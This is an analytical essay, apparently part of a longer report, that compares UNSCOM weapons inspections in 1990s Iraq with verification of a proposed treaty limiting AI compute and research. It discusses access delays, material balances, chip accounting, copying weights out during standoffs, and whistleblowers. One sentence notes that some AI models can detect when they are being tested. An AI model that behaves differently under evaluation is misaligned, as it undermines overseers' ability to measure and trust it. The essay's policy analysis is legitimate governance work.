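| Sensitive sites, June 1996 | A team names six sites. Iraq refuses access to four. | The Council condemns Iraq and demands access. | At most 12 | Iraq promises access everywhere. UNSCOM accepts special rules for some sites. |
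| American inspectors, October and November 1997 | UNSCOM wants to choose its own staff. Iraq orders the Americans out. | The Council warns of "serious consequences" and bans travel by the officials responsible. | 22 | Iraq readmits the full staff. UNSCOM holds an emergency session on its methods. |
| Presidential sites, September 1997 to February 1998 | UNSCOM wants access to every site. Iraq eventually closes eight to it. | The United States and Britain come close to attacking. | 149 | Iraq opens the eight sites. The UN accepts separate procedures for them. |

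In the first confrontation, Iraq was moving calutrons, large electromagnets that separate the isotopes of uranium. Iraq drove the calutrons away, but inspectors later seized and destroyed them. The refusal also led the Council to send a mission to Baghdad, which obtained Iraq's promise that inspectors could stop and search moving vehicles.

In September, Iraqi officials confiscated one set of documents from inspectors who were already inside the building. The team refused to hand over a second set and spent four days in the car park, until the threat of force persuaded Iraq to let them leave with the papers.

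The Ministry of Agriculture dispute ended much less well for UNSCOM, which had information it considered reliable that the building held archives on forbidden programmes. When a team got in, the evidence was consistent with Iraq having removed items during the wait. Iraq had formally conceded the right of entry, but by then the search was probably worthless.

The flight ban of January 1993 coincided with Iraqi incursions into Kuwaiti territory and challenges to the allied no-fly zones over Iraq, so the strikes that followed were not only about inspections. More than a hundred aircraft attacked on 13 January. On 17 January the United States fired about forty cruise missiles at an industrial complex outside Baghdad, and 75 aircraft struck again the next day. Iraq gave way on 19 January, the last full day of George H. W. Bush's presidency. Saiontz (1997), in *A Chronology of Diminishing Response*,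 reports that Russia, Italy and Denmark privately expressed concern about the use of force, and that even Britain and France appeared to distance themselves from the cruise missile attack.

### The rules for sensitive sites

In March 1996 Iraq held up inspectors at five sites for as long as 17 hours. That June it refused access outright to military sites that UNSCOM suspected of helping to hide weapons. The Security Council demanded immediate access on 12 June, and the next day Iraq refused again. The United Nations' *Report by the Chief Inspector of UNSCOM 150 on the helicopter incident* (1996) describes an attempt to watch two of the blocked sites from the air on 14 June. Iraq had not objected to the flight plan the day before, but as the UNSCOM helicopter approached the first site, an Iraqi pilot on board denied it permission to fly over because the site was "sensitive".

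Rolf Ekeus, who then headed UNSCOM, flew to Baghdad and on 22 June signed a joint statement with Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister. Iraq promised immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to all sites, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. Ekeus issued separate rules, known as modalities, for sites that Iraq declared sensitive. When inspectors arrived at one, Iraq had to freeze all movement inside. The team would wait for a senior Iraqi official and then send in a small party (four people in one later case).

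Ekeus defended the rules years later to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. In the inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, he says that the rules caused some delay but that inspectors kept control of the exits and watched from helicopters. He also says that every Council member except the United States and Britain welcomed the rules. Hans Blix, who later headed UNMOVIC, wrote that both the Americans and the Iraqis saw the rules as a limit on rights the Council had granted.

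Ekeus had a reasonable case, because an hour's delay need not matter much if the contents of a building cannot leave. "I am convinced there is no standoff after these talks," he said in Baghdad, according to Reuters' *Iraq Agrees to Grant United Nations Arms Experts Immediate Access*. Less than a month later, Iraq stopped a team on the road to another site, saying the route crossed "presidential areas". Aziz offered to facilitate a visit himself, and inspectors reached the site on 21 July, five days after their first attempt. The Iraqis acknowledged suspicious vehicle movements nearby but said the vehicles had carried concrete pillars, which were the size and shape of Scud missiles, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996).

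The freeze failed in September 1997. On 13 September, Iraqi vehicles moved about inside a sensitive site, and an Iraqi on board an UNSCOM helicopter manhandled an inspector who was trying to photograph them. Four days later, a team waited 50 minutes outside a building in central Baghdad for the senior official to arrive. While they waited, the inspectors saw and filmed people moving files, burning documents and tipping cans of ash into a river. UNSCOM concluded that this had invalidated the inspection. Its team had controlled the gate, as Ekeus intended, but that did not stop people inside from destroying documents.

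### From sensitive to presidential sites

Ten days later Iraq refused to apply even these rules. On 27 September, 29 September and 1 October it blocked teams on their way to three sites that it called presidential or residential. The chief inspector offered to follow the sensitive-site procedure, but Iraq would not admit him on any terms. UNSCOM abandoned all three inspections because the delay had ruined them.

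On 29 October Iraq announced that it would no longer deal with Americans on UNSCOM's staff. While diplomats argued, inspectors lost track of equipment they had been monitoring. According to the United Nations, Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus in July, told reporters that Iraq had blocked teams on 6 and 7 November when they tried to trace some of it. Even automatic monitoring depended on visits, because the air samplers UNSCOM had installed at some sites to detect forbidden chemical work needed their cassettes changed regularly. UN sources told the news agency IPS that only four of the fifteen Council members, the United States, Britain, Costa Rica and Poland, favoured punishing Iraq for moving the equipment.

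Russia persuaded Iraq to take back the whole staff on 20 November. Within a month Butler reported that Iraq would not admit inspectors to a class of "presidential and sovereign" sites. In January 1998 Iraq also stopped cooperating with one team, saying it had too many Americans and Britons. War looked likely when Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, went to Baghdad in February. He came back with a memorandum in which Iraq again promised immediate and unrestricted access. In return the UN created a special group under a separate commissioner, with its own procedures, to inspect the eight presidential sites.

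Inspectors finished their first visits to those sites on 4 April, 40 days after the agreement and more than six months after Iraq had first turned teams away. A UN survey party had measured the grounds in the meantime. With that much warning, the visits could establish the principle of access and show what was there in April, but they could reveal little about what had been there the previous September. Access elsewhere improved for a while. Butler told the Council in May that Iraq had done enough for the travel ban to end, but Iraq suspended cooperation again in August.

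### Did threats work?

Iraq sometimes made concessions without an open threat of force, so the common reading that threats won entry every time, but on worse terms each time, overstates the role of threats. Iraq gave way after an explicit threat of force in September 1991, after bombing in January 1993 and with an attack looming in February 1998. In July 1992, however, the Council made no new threat, and the inspectors left before Iraq admitted anyone. The settlements of June 1996 and November 1997 came through negotiation, after even vaguer warnings. American forces stayed in the region throughout, so Iraq could never entirely discount an attack.

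The inspectors' terms of access improved before they worsened. Between 1991 and 1993 the inspectors gained the right to search vehicles, kept their documents and regained their flights. Iraq also backed down later in 1993 over cameras at two missile engine test stands, after another Council warning in June. The UN's formal concessions began in 1996, by which time the Council had become more cautious. Writing in June 1997, before the worst disputes over access, Saiontz pointed out that the Council had not found Iraq in "material breach" since June 1993. Governments understood that phrase as permitting military action.

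Alterman's conclusion in the United States Institute of Peace volume fits the evidence better. He writes that the allies could often reverse a particular Iraqi action but could not change Iraq's behaviour. He thinks Iraq was testing how its opponents would respond and wearing down their resolve. Iraq usually risked little by refusing, since at worst it would have to grant access it already owed. In the meantime it could remove whatever it wanted to protect, and sometimes it obtained a new rule.

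Repeated crises also strained the governments making the threats. Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector, alleged that the United States called off inspections at least seven times between November 1997 and August 1998 because it feared finding a violation would start a confrontation. If he was right, American officials had begun to avoid demands they might have to enforce.

According to the Iraq Inquiry, Aziz explained the refusals in a letter of June 1997, citing "serious and real concerns" about access to places important to sovereignty and national security. American officials wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, so it had reason to keep foreigners out of its leader's residences whether or not the buildings contained weapons. Inspectors who were refused entry could not tell whether Iraq was hiding weapons or protecting its security.

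### The challenge inspection in the draft treaty

The annotated treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give inspectors less freedom than UNSCOM had on paper. Its challenge inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member could request an inspection of a suspected site, and the new agency's analysts could also prompt one. If a majority of the agency's council approved, the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the call. During that time, officials from the agency or a member state could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, though the council could change the limit by majority vote.

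UNSCOM tried to keep a site secret until its team reached the gate. The draft would give the host up to a day's notice of the location before anyone entered. The host could also reject individual inspectors, a right that Iraq failed to win when it expelled the Americans in 1997. These concessions may be necessary to get governments to consent, because none would willingly sign what Iraq signed in 1991, and AI data centres contain trade and military secrets that a rival would like to see.

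Inspectors might also wait longer than the formal deadline of 24 hours. Iraq was required to admit inspectors immediately, but its delays ran from 50 minutes to several months. The draft's own procedures could also slow entry. If a member first raised its concern through the dispute procedure, it would have to give the other side five days to explain itself. If the council then spent a day seeking consensus and the host used its full 24 hours, inspectors would enter a week after the complaint. The member could save five of those days by requesting an inspection directly.

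The treaty's 20 challenge inspections a year are for suspicions, while permanent monitoring of declared sites would handle routine checks. UNSCOM carried out far more visiting inspections, 170 in six months, but many of those were routine. Still, a single UNSCOM team named six sites in one week of June 1996. A country that spread its forbidden chips over many buildings, or ran up large electricity bills at a few innocent ones, might exhaust the allowance unless the council voted to raise it.

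The watchers also have to reach the site. The drafters suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Nobody can promise that for a secret site. If the journey did take 12 hours, half the notice period would pass with no one watching the gate. Inspectors who lived in the country, as UNSCOM's monitors did in Baghdad, could arrive much sooner.

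### How far a training run gets during a standoff

A training run continues while diplomats argue, so a delay can be measured in computation. Suppose that an H100 achieves half its maximum of 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The work needed to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations is then:

10^24 / (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 × 86,400) ≈ 23,400 chip-days

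One chip would need 23,400 days. Sixteen chips, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored, would need four years. A thousand would need 23 days, and ten thousand about 56 hours. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on an H100, would halve these times.

The next table applies the calculation to delays in Iraq and to the treaty's notice period. The middle column gives the number of H100s that could complete a run of 10^24 operations in each period. The last column gives the share of the run that a thousand chips would complete.

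| Delay | H100s needed to complete the run | Share completed by 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes (Baghdad, September 1997) | 673,000 | 0.15% |
| 17 hours (longest wait, March 1996) | 33,000 | 3% |
| 24 hours (draft treaty) | 23,400 | 4% |
| 4 days (car park, 1991) | 5,850 | 17% |
| 11 days (flight ban, 1993) | 2,130 | 47% |
| 23 days (Ministry of Agriculture, 1992) | 1,020 | 98% |
| 149 days (presidential sites, 1997–98) | 157 | More than six complete runs |

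The 24-hour notice period would matter little for a hidden cluster of a thousand chips, but a dispute as long as the one at the Ministry of Agriculture would last almost exactly as long as the forbidden run. Inspectors would rarely ask for entry on the first day, so a shorter delay could also be enough. If intelligence agencies noticed the cluster on day 20, the operator would need only another three and a half days to finish the run, and a standoff as long as the one in the car park would provide that time.

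The problem may be less urgent than these figures make it look. The drafters set the limit at 10^24 operations because they expect models below it to be safe with the methods of 2025, so a country that exceeded it would have broken the treaty but might not have built anything dangerous. A run of 10^26 operations would take ten thousand chips about 234 days, and during a four-day standoff they would complete less than 2 per cent of it. Delay is most damaging when a run is nearly complete, when the cluster is very large, or when better algorithms have made a small run dangerous.

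### What a cordon can hold

Delay would hamper an AI inspector more than these computing times suggest, because training produces a file. Iraq had to load its calutrons on vehicles, which inspectors could chase. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them without removing the original. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A network connection of one gigabit a second could send it abroad in 53 minutes, about as long as the inspectors waited outside the building in Baghdad. At 25 gigabits a second, the bandwidth above which the draft treats separate machines as one cluster, it would take about two minutes.

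The operator doesn't have to wait for the run to end, either. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and can resume from the latest one on other machines. If inspectors shut down the thousand-chip cluster on day 20, the operator could already have sent a checkpoint elsewhere. Another thousand chips could then finish the run in three and a half days, or sixteen chips in an unmonitored office could finish it in about seven months.

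A missile that UNSCOM missed was still a single object that a later search might find. Once a copy of a model has left the building, inspectors can seize every computer inside and still not know how many other copies exist. The difference from Iraq is one of degree, since Iraqi officials could also photocopy weapons designs. But Iraq still had to build a factory to turn a design into weapons, while a finished model needs only enough chips to run it.

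Watching the perimeter would still be worthwhile. A thousand H100s in standard eight-chip servers fill 125 machines, which would be difficult to move past guards and cameras unnoticed. Keeping the chips in place would deny the operator the hardware for another large run. Searches at the gate might find a drive in someone's bag, though a small one is easy to hide. Observers at the fence could not stop staff from deleting the records of what the chips had been doing, the digital equivalent of the fire in Baghdad, or from transferring data out by cable.

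The 1996 rules required Iraq to freeze activity as soon as inspectors arrived, a safeguard that the treaty's challenge inspection lacks. An AI version could require the host to disconnect the site from outside networks and stop its chips when the agency gives notice, rather than a day later when the team enters. The drafters already want countries to keep AI chips apart from other computers, so the shutdown would not have to cut off a hospital or a bank. A host could disobey, as Iraq did. But a large cluster that kept running would draw power and give off heat, which observers could detect from outside with a thermal camera or access to the electricity meter.

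## Checking declarations and finding what is hidden

Inspectors could count what they saw at a site, but they also needed to know how much should be there. The Security Council expected Iraq to provide that figure by declaring everything it had. Kelley recalls that Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and covered only activities the IAEA had monitored before the war. The inspectors therefore had to estimate what Iraq had themselves, using the material balance.

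### The missing growth medium

A material balance compares what a country made or imported with what it used, destroyed or still has:

produced + imported = used + destroyed + in stock + missing

If inspectors can fill in every other term in the material balance, they can calculate the last one, which is how much they still need to look for. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999), the commission's final long report, describes the balance as the cornerstone of its missile work. Each term needs evidence. Exporters can confirm what they sold, but often only the inspected state knows what it used or threw away.

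The clearest example is growth medium, a nutrient mixture that laboratories use to grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, and a weapons programme would use large amounts to produce anthrax. The figures below come from an UNSCOM report that the United Nations (1995) circulated that April. The third row is hospital use multiplied by the manufacturer's guarantee of four to five years.

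| Growth medium | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Imported in 1988 by a state purchasing agency | about 39 |
| Used by all Iraqi hospitals in a year | less than 0.2 |
| Most that hospitals could use before the guarantee ran out | 1 |
| Found in storage | about 22 |
| Missing | about 17 |

The missing 17 tonnes would have supplied Iraq's hospitals for at least 85 years.

Iraq said that the agency had bought the medium for the Ministry of Health and had ordered far too much by mistake. It said the missing part had gone to provincial hospitals in 1989, where rioters destroyed it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. UNSCOM found several problems with this account. Medium spoils soon after opening, so hospitals buy it in packs of a kilogram or less, but this medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The order left out the types that hospitals used most, and the types it included were suited to making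 anthrax and botulinum toxin. None of the missing medium had gone to Baghdad or other places without riots. Nobody had resupplied the hospitals that lost theirs, although tonnes remained in store. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

The gap alone did not prove that Iraq had made weapons, because a badly run ministry can lose track of a great deal. UNSCOM's case was strong because other evidence supported it. A foreign supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax. A plant at Al Hakam, which Iraq described as an animal feed factory, had expensive air filters and tight security that feed production did not require. Even so, UNSCOM concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had produced biological agents. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), UNSCOM attempted this balance only during a review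 in autumn 1994, more than three years after inspections began.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to Rolf Ekeus that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and produced large quantities of agent. The evidence on growth medium was only one reason. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records that in late May Tariq Aziz had offered to address the biological question if Iraq saw a prospect of sanctions relief. UNSCOM's next report was positive enough about missiles and chemical weapons for Iraq to go ahead. But Iraq would probably have had nothing to offer on biological weapons if UNSCOM had not already made Iraq's denials hard to believe.

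Iraq still denied that it had put any of the agents into weapons. UNSCOM also strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new figures for agent production and medium consumption to account for the missing tonnes. This is a weakness of the method, because inspectors who reveal the size of a gap also tell the other side what number to invent.

### Declaring only what inspectors already knew

Iraq later acknowledged that in 1991 it had decided to limit its disclosures so that it could keep substantial forbidden weapons and capabilities. Immediately after Resolution 687, it held back two-thirds of its operational long-range missiles. Stephen Black, who worked at UNSCOM headquarters, writes in the Carnegie Endowment's 2002 volume on Iraq that officials surrendered the least modern and least effective weapons. They kept the documents needed to restart the programmes, and as much research and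 production equipment as they could pass off as civilian. They meant to hide the nuclear and biological programmes entirely.

When inspectors produced evidence of something undeclared, Iraqi officials usually admitted that item and little else, then issued a new "full, final and complete" declaration. Jonathan Tucker, a former inspector, said at the Arms Control Association's 2002 briefing *Disarming Iraq* that UNSCOM teams at first told the Iraqis what they knew, which helped Iraq tailor its next declaration. The teams later learned to withhold some of what they knew.

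In a smaller example from Kelley, American analysts drew site maps for the inspectors from secret satellite images and gave each building an arbitrary number. The Iraqis saw the maps and began using the American numbers in their answers. When inspectors obtained documents that used Iraq's own numbering, Iraqi officials refused to say which buildings the numbers referred to, and the inspectors often failed to work it out.

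Garry Dillon, who led the IAEA Action Team from 1997 to 1999, warns in the Carnegie volume against judging a state by how helpful it seems. A state will cooperate until inspectors ask for something it does not want to give. Inspectors who visit the wrong places and ask the wrong questions may therefore report full cooperation.

### The secret destruction of 1991

In the summer and autumn of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, without the supervision Resolution 687 required. It told UNSCOM only in March 1992, and said it had also destroyed the programmes' documents.

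Iraq used the secret destruction to hide other parts of its missile program. In 1992 it declared that it had destroyed 89 long-range missiles. UNSCOM's experts later concluded that it had destroyed 83, and Iraq admitted inflating the figure. The inflated figure hid undeclared tests and Iraq's efforts to build its own missile engines. Iraq also said that it had destroyed five imported launchers in July 1991. In 1997, after UNSCOM showed that this was wrong, Iraq changed the date to October 1991.

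For imported missiles, inspectors managed to repair most of the damage. Iraq had bought 819 of them from the Soviet Union, and the supplier gave UNSCOM delivery figures and the serial numbers of engines and other parts. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors dug up wreckage at the destruction sites and examined it in laboratories. UNSCOM reported this balance:

| What happened to the missiles | Number | Main evidence |
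|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents, some confirmed by independent sources |
| Used in tests and development, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents, some confirmed by independent sources |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents, nearly all confirmed by independent sources |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors watched |
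| Destroyed secretly, 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents, and engine remains from 83 missiles |
| Total | 819 | |

In November 1997 UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 imported missiles were accounted for. This was a remarkable result for a hostile country, though inspectors had watched the destruction or found the remains of only 131. For most of the others they depended on Iraqi documents. The count also left out missiles that Iraq had built itself. Iraq said it had destroyed seven of these, but inspectors found no remains and had no foreign supplier to ask how many had existed.

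Chemical munitions were much harder to count. Iraq said it had destroyed 29,662 shells, bombs and other munitions on its own, most of them empty. According to an account held by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, UNSCOM accepted the destruction of about 13,660. Iraq said it had melted down another 15,900 empty ones, which nobody could count from the melted metal. About a hundred more, which Iraq said it had filled with biological agents, remained unaccounted for. The Iraq Inquiry attributes the gaps in the munitions balance mainly to the secret destruction.

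Inspectors would have found the same sort of scrap and the same lack of records whether Iraq had melted all 15,900 munitions, as it claimed, or melted 10,000 and hidden the rest. They could have trusted Iraq's word only if it had been reliable before, and Iraq had already given them false numbers and dates. American forces found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion, so most of the destruction Iraq described had probably happened. But UNSCOM could not establish this in the 1990s, and by then Iraq could do little to prove it.

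Some of the missing items also mattered militarily. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent and argued that the agent would have decayed long ago. Inspectors then recovered a dozen mustard shells at a former storage site and found that the agent was still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years.

Inspectors also could not be sure of the figure they started from. In July 1998 an inspector found a document on Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s, but Iraqi officials took it and refused to return it. According to the document, Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared. If the document was correct, Iraq had entered 1991 with about 6,000 more bombs than inspectors were trying to account for.

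### Hussein Kamel and the farm documents

Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, left Baghdad on 7 August 1995 and reached Jordan the next day. Iraq had been threatening to end cooperation on 31 August unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions. Within a week of Kamel's departure, it dropped the deadline and invited Ekeus back. On 17 August Aziz told Ekeus that Kamel had hidden information from the rest of the leadership. That evening Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

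Three days later, as he prepared to leave, Ekeus complained publicly that he had not received a single document. An Iraqi general asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that the general said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus's team found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and forbidden components. The boxes held well over half a million pages, most about the nuclear programme.

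Iraq's leaders seem to have disclosed their biological bombs and warheads because they expected Kamel to reveal them. Tucker said in 2002 that Kamel was the one who revealed the weapons, but Iraq admitted to them on 17 August, and Ekeus did not interview Kamel until the evening of 22 August. In the record of that meeting, UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), Ekeus offers the figure of 25 warheads and Kamel agrees.

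Kamel told Ekeus that Iraq had destroyed all its forbidden weapons after inspections began, but had kept blueprints, computer disks and two missile launchers so that it could resume production later. He was less reliable on details. He said Iraq had ended its work on the nerve agent VX after the war with Iran, but the farm documents and later Iraqi admissions showed that it had continued until December 1990. He also thought Iraq had not flight-tested chemical warheads, but Iraq soon admitted to three such tests.

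The papers forced UNSCOM to revise conclusions it had already given to the Security Council. In June 1995 Ekeus had reported that the bulk of the work on missiles and chemical weapons was complete. By October UNSCOM had found that Iraq had made VX on an industrial scale, not only in a laboratory, and had not declared at least $100 million of chemical weapons purchases. Iraq had also put biological agents into munitions it had declared as chemical, so the existing balance for chemical munitions was wrong. UNSCOM wrote in 1999 that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years.

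In a further report later that year, the United Nations (1995) said the disclosures had greatly sped up the work, since inspectors would otherwise have spent long periods tracing Iraq's foreign purchases. But Iraq had chosen what to put in the boxes, which held no records from the headquarters of the military industries or from the Ministry of Defence. Kamel himself called the claim that the documents had been hidden at his farm a joke. From then on UNSCOM relied much less on declarations and looked for physical remains, original documents and the people doing the hiding. The search for those people led to the more aggressive inspections of 1996 to 1998.

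### What inspectors destroyed and what they watched

Despite the deception, inspectors eliminated most of the weapons Iraq still had. *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (Hatt, 2001) reports, from British Ministry of Defence totals published in 1999, that UNSCOM destroyed or disabled 48 Scud missiles, a very large gun known as the "supergun", 690 tonnes of chemical agents, 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals needed to make them and about 38,000 chemical munitions. (Hatt's text has 38,000 tonnes of munitions, apparently a slip.) Hatt, a British official who served as an UNSCOM commissioner, says this was more than the 1991 bombing campaign had destroyed.

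Dillon reports that by October 1997 the nuclear Action Team had supervised the demolition of more than 50,000 square metres of factory space and the destruction of about 2,000 weapons-related items and 600 tonnes of special alloys. Besides removing the weapons-usable uranium, it had taken control of about 500 tonnes of natural uranium. It had made some 500 site inspections, which took more than 5,000 person-days.

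Destroying weapons did not stop Iraq from making new ones in civilian plants, so from 1994 resident teams watched equipment that had both civilian and military uses. The United Nations described the system as it stood in October 1995:

| Field | Sites | Equipment and visits |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | More than 30 under routine inspection | Over 40 cameras at 16 sites, more than 120 tagged machines, over 450 inspections |
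| Chemical | 62 chemical sites and 18 universities and institutes surveyed | 19 air samplers at 6 sites, over 200 inspections |
| Biological | 79 | 22 cameras at 3 sites, over 150 inspections or visits since April |

The biological list included 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, because the vessels that ferment beer can also grow bacteria. The list was long partly because Iraq had not said where it had done its weapons work.

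Monitoring caught some violations quickly. In 1995 UNSCOM ordered Iraq to stop using several missile production machines and prepare them for destruction, but cameras showed staff still running them. That summer, chemical inspectors noticed that four pieces of tagged equipment had been moved. Monitoring of purchases was less successful. Fouad El-Khatib, a former chief inspector, writes in the Carnegie volume that between 1993 and 1998 Iraq covertly negotiated with more than 500 companies in over 40 countries, in breach of sanctions. Some of those negotiations led to deliveries.

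Most major discoveries came from several sources at once, so the table below gives the one that seems to have mattered most.

| Discovery | Main source |
|---|---|
| Reports on nuclear bomb design, September 1991 | Inspectors' search of offices that American intelligence had identified |
| Centrifuge production equipment, from 1991 | Serial numbers of machines that foreign firms had delivered |
| Missing growth medium, 1995 | Supplier records |
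| Forbidden use of missile machinery, 1995 | Monitoring cameras |
| Biological bombs and warheads, August 1995 | Iraqi admission after Kamel's defection |
| Full scale of VX production, autumn 1995 | Farm documents, released after the defection |
| Fate of the imported missiles, 1997 | Supplier records and excavation |
| Traces of VX on destroyed warheads, 1998 | Laboratory tests on excavated fragments |

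Surprise visits were most productive before Iraq learned how inspectors worked. Supplier records stayed useful for longer because Iraq could not alter a foreign company's files. The defection produced the largest body of evidence, but nobody could have planned it. It also came after UNSCOM had forced Iraq to admit the biological programme, so the inspectors did not depend entirely on an insider.

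### Counting chips

AI chips suit a material balance better than most of what inspectors looked for in Iraq. A few companies design and make nearly all of them, so inspectors could obtain production figures from the makers and check them against factory records. Chips also last. Iraq had fired more than 600 of its missiles in two wars, and inspectors had to reconstruct those launches from old papers. A chip that has finished a job is still in its rack. The balance for one country would be:

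made + imported = in declared sites + exported + scrapped + missing

Scher and colleagues would have the governments in their proposed coalition track new chips from the factory onwards to stop them being smuggled out of the monitoring system. Chips already sold are harder to find because many have passed through resellers or changed hands. To locate them, Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reporting by owners, intelligence, public information and data on electricity use, and rely on challenge inspections and whistleblowers to find what those sources miss. If manufacturers have kept serial numbers, inspectors could match them to chips in declared buildings, as UNSCOM did with missile engines.

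But a chip balance would need to be very accurate. UNSCOM failed to account for 2 of 819 imported missiles, or about 0.24 per cent. The same error rate in a stock of a million H100s would leave about 2,400 chips unaccounted for. At half their top speed, those chips could finish a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in less than ten days, though a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than two and a half years.

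Scrapped chips could cause the same problem as Iraq's melted shells. Chips fail, and companies replace old ones. If a government let owners discard them without witnesses, it might later give an honest account that nobody could check. An agreement could avoid this by requiring owners to keep retired chips until an inspector had recorded the serial numbers and watched the chips being destroyed. The rule would need to apply from the first day, because inspectors could not witness destruction that had already happened.

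Inspectors would also lack the kind of comparison that exposed Iraq. Its hospitals needed less than 200 kg of growth medium a year, so they could not explain 39 tonnes. Nobody can set a comparable ceiling on a country's legitimate demand for computing, because a company could use the same ten thousand chips to serve customers or to train a forbidden model.

### What inspectors could learn about a chip's use

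For this reason the drafters would monitor the chips as well as count them. The first task is to distinguish training from inference. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first, but hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips will eventually allow fewer visits and a wider range of permitted uses.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), which builds on the earlier draft, gives the most detailed account of what such monitoring might establish. Software could classify a chip's work from its power consumption, its memory traffic and the organisation using it. For declared training runs, inspectors could review the code and the data. They could scan users' questions to a model and its answers for signs that someone is using it for forbidden research. Or they could allow chips to run only models on an approved list.

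These checks all work only on chips whose location inspectors know, and a chip owner might disguise forbidden work as permitted work. Scher points out that it is hard to tell whether a chip is running an approved model when the hardware and software are proprietary. The closest existing technology, the locks that publishers put on films and music, has a poor record. Several of the methods are still research projects, and Scher says chip-use verification in particular needs substantial development.

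The condemned missile machines were easier for UNSCOM to monitor by camera than AI chips would be. Iraq was not supposed to run the machines at all, so any movement on the tape was a violation. An AI chip can legitimately run all day, so an inspector has to know something about what it is computing, which is also what companies and governments most want to keep private. Scher proposes having software examine the work and report only whether it found a violation. The inspected state would then have to trust that the software leaked nothing, and the inspectors would have to trust that it had examined everything and that nobody had given it misleading data.

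### Why research is harder to verify

Inspectors would have much less to look for when enforcing the drafts' ban on research into better algorithms than when enforcing their limits on chips. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that researchers developed around half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models, with less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster the drafts leave unmonitored. Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster in the world.

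A secret team would eventually want a large cluster, and inspectors might still notice it then. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only at scale. Scher therefore thinks it especially useful to check the code of monitored training runs for unpublished methods. The check would not expose the original research, but it could stop a team from applying its results on the biggest machines.

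People are also easier to list than ideas. Scher reasonably estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. Most would stop if governments made the work a crime. He guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Even 1 per cent of a very large field might be a serious programme if a government gathered those researchers in one place.

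Automation could make the list of people less useful. AI companies are already trying to automate much of their own research, and Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of it by the time any agreement takes effect. Someone could copy an AI system that does research as easily as any other file, and a small model might run on ordinary consumer hardware. Automation matters most for the danger that Scher puts first, a secret data centre, because if AI systems can do the research, the site no longer needs scarce human experts who might talk. But governments could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could decently monitor people.

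Scher lists 28 possible measures, 12 of them for organisations that openly do related work. These include resident auditors, automatic review of code, and advance registration of research plans. Another is to test new models for abilities that their known training cannot explain. This resembles a material balance, with computation and known methods on one side and the model's ability on the other. An unexplained gain would suggest that someone had found a better algorithm. But researchers cannot yet predict a model's abilities accurately from its inputs, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Inspectors would also need access to the model. A surprising test score would justify an investigation, as the missing growth medium did, but it would be weaker evidence because inspectors cannot measure ability as precisely as they can weigh growth medium.

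Iraq's biological weapons programme is probably the nearest historical parallel to a hidden AI research project. It began with about ten people in 1985 and used equipment that any vaccine plant might own, and Iraq officially denied it through four years of inspections. But Iraq had to buy growth medium by the tonne to make weapons, while an AI research project might never need such a conspicuous purchase.

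### Whistleblowers and defectors

Insiders matter more when so little is visible from outside. Scher and colleagues would use whistleblowers to help locate chips and to verify the research ban. In the 2026 paper, Scher informally weighs the benefits and drawbacks of eight ways of dealing with covert projects and ranks whistleblowers first. In 2002, El-Khatib similarly proposed that Iraq pass a law making it legal and praiseworthy for its citizens to report rearmament to an international authority.

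Scher suggests protecting informants with secure reporting channels (some of them anonymous), financial rewards, and a promise of asylum that covers their families. He bases the rewards on a programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that trains a secret model pays no fine, so the other members would have to fund the reward for reporting it.

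Kamel's fate supports the case for asylum. He returned to Baghdad in February 1996 and was killed within days. A less powerful official with relatives still in Iraq would have had even more reason to stay silent.

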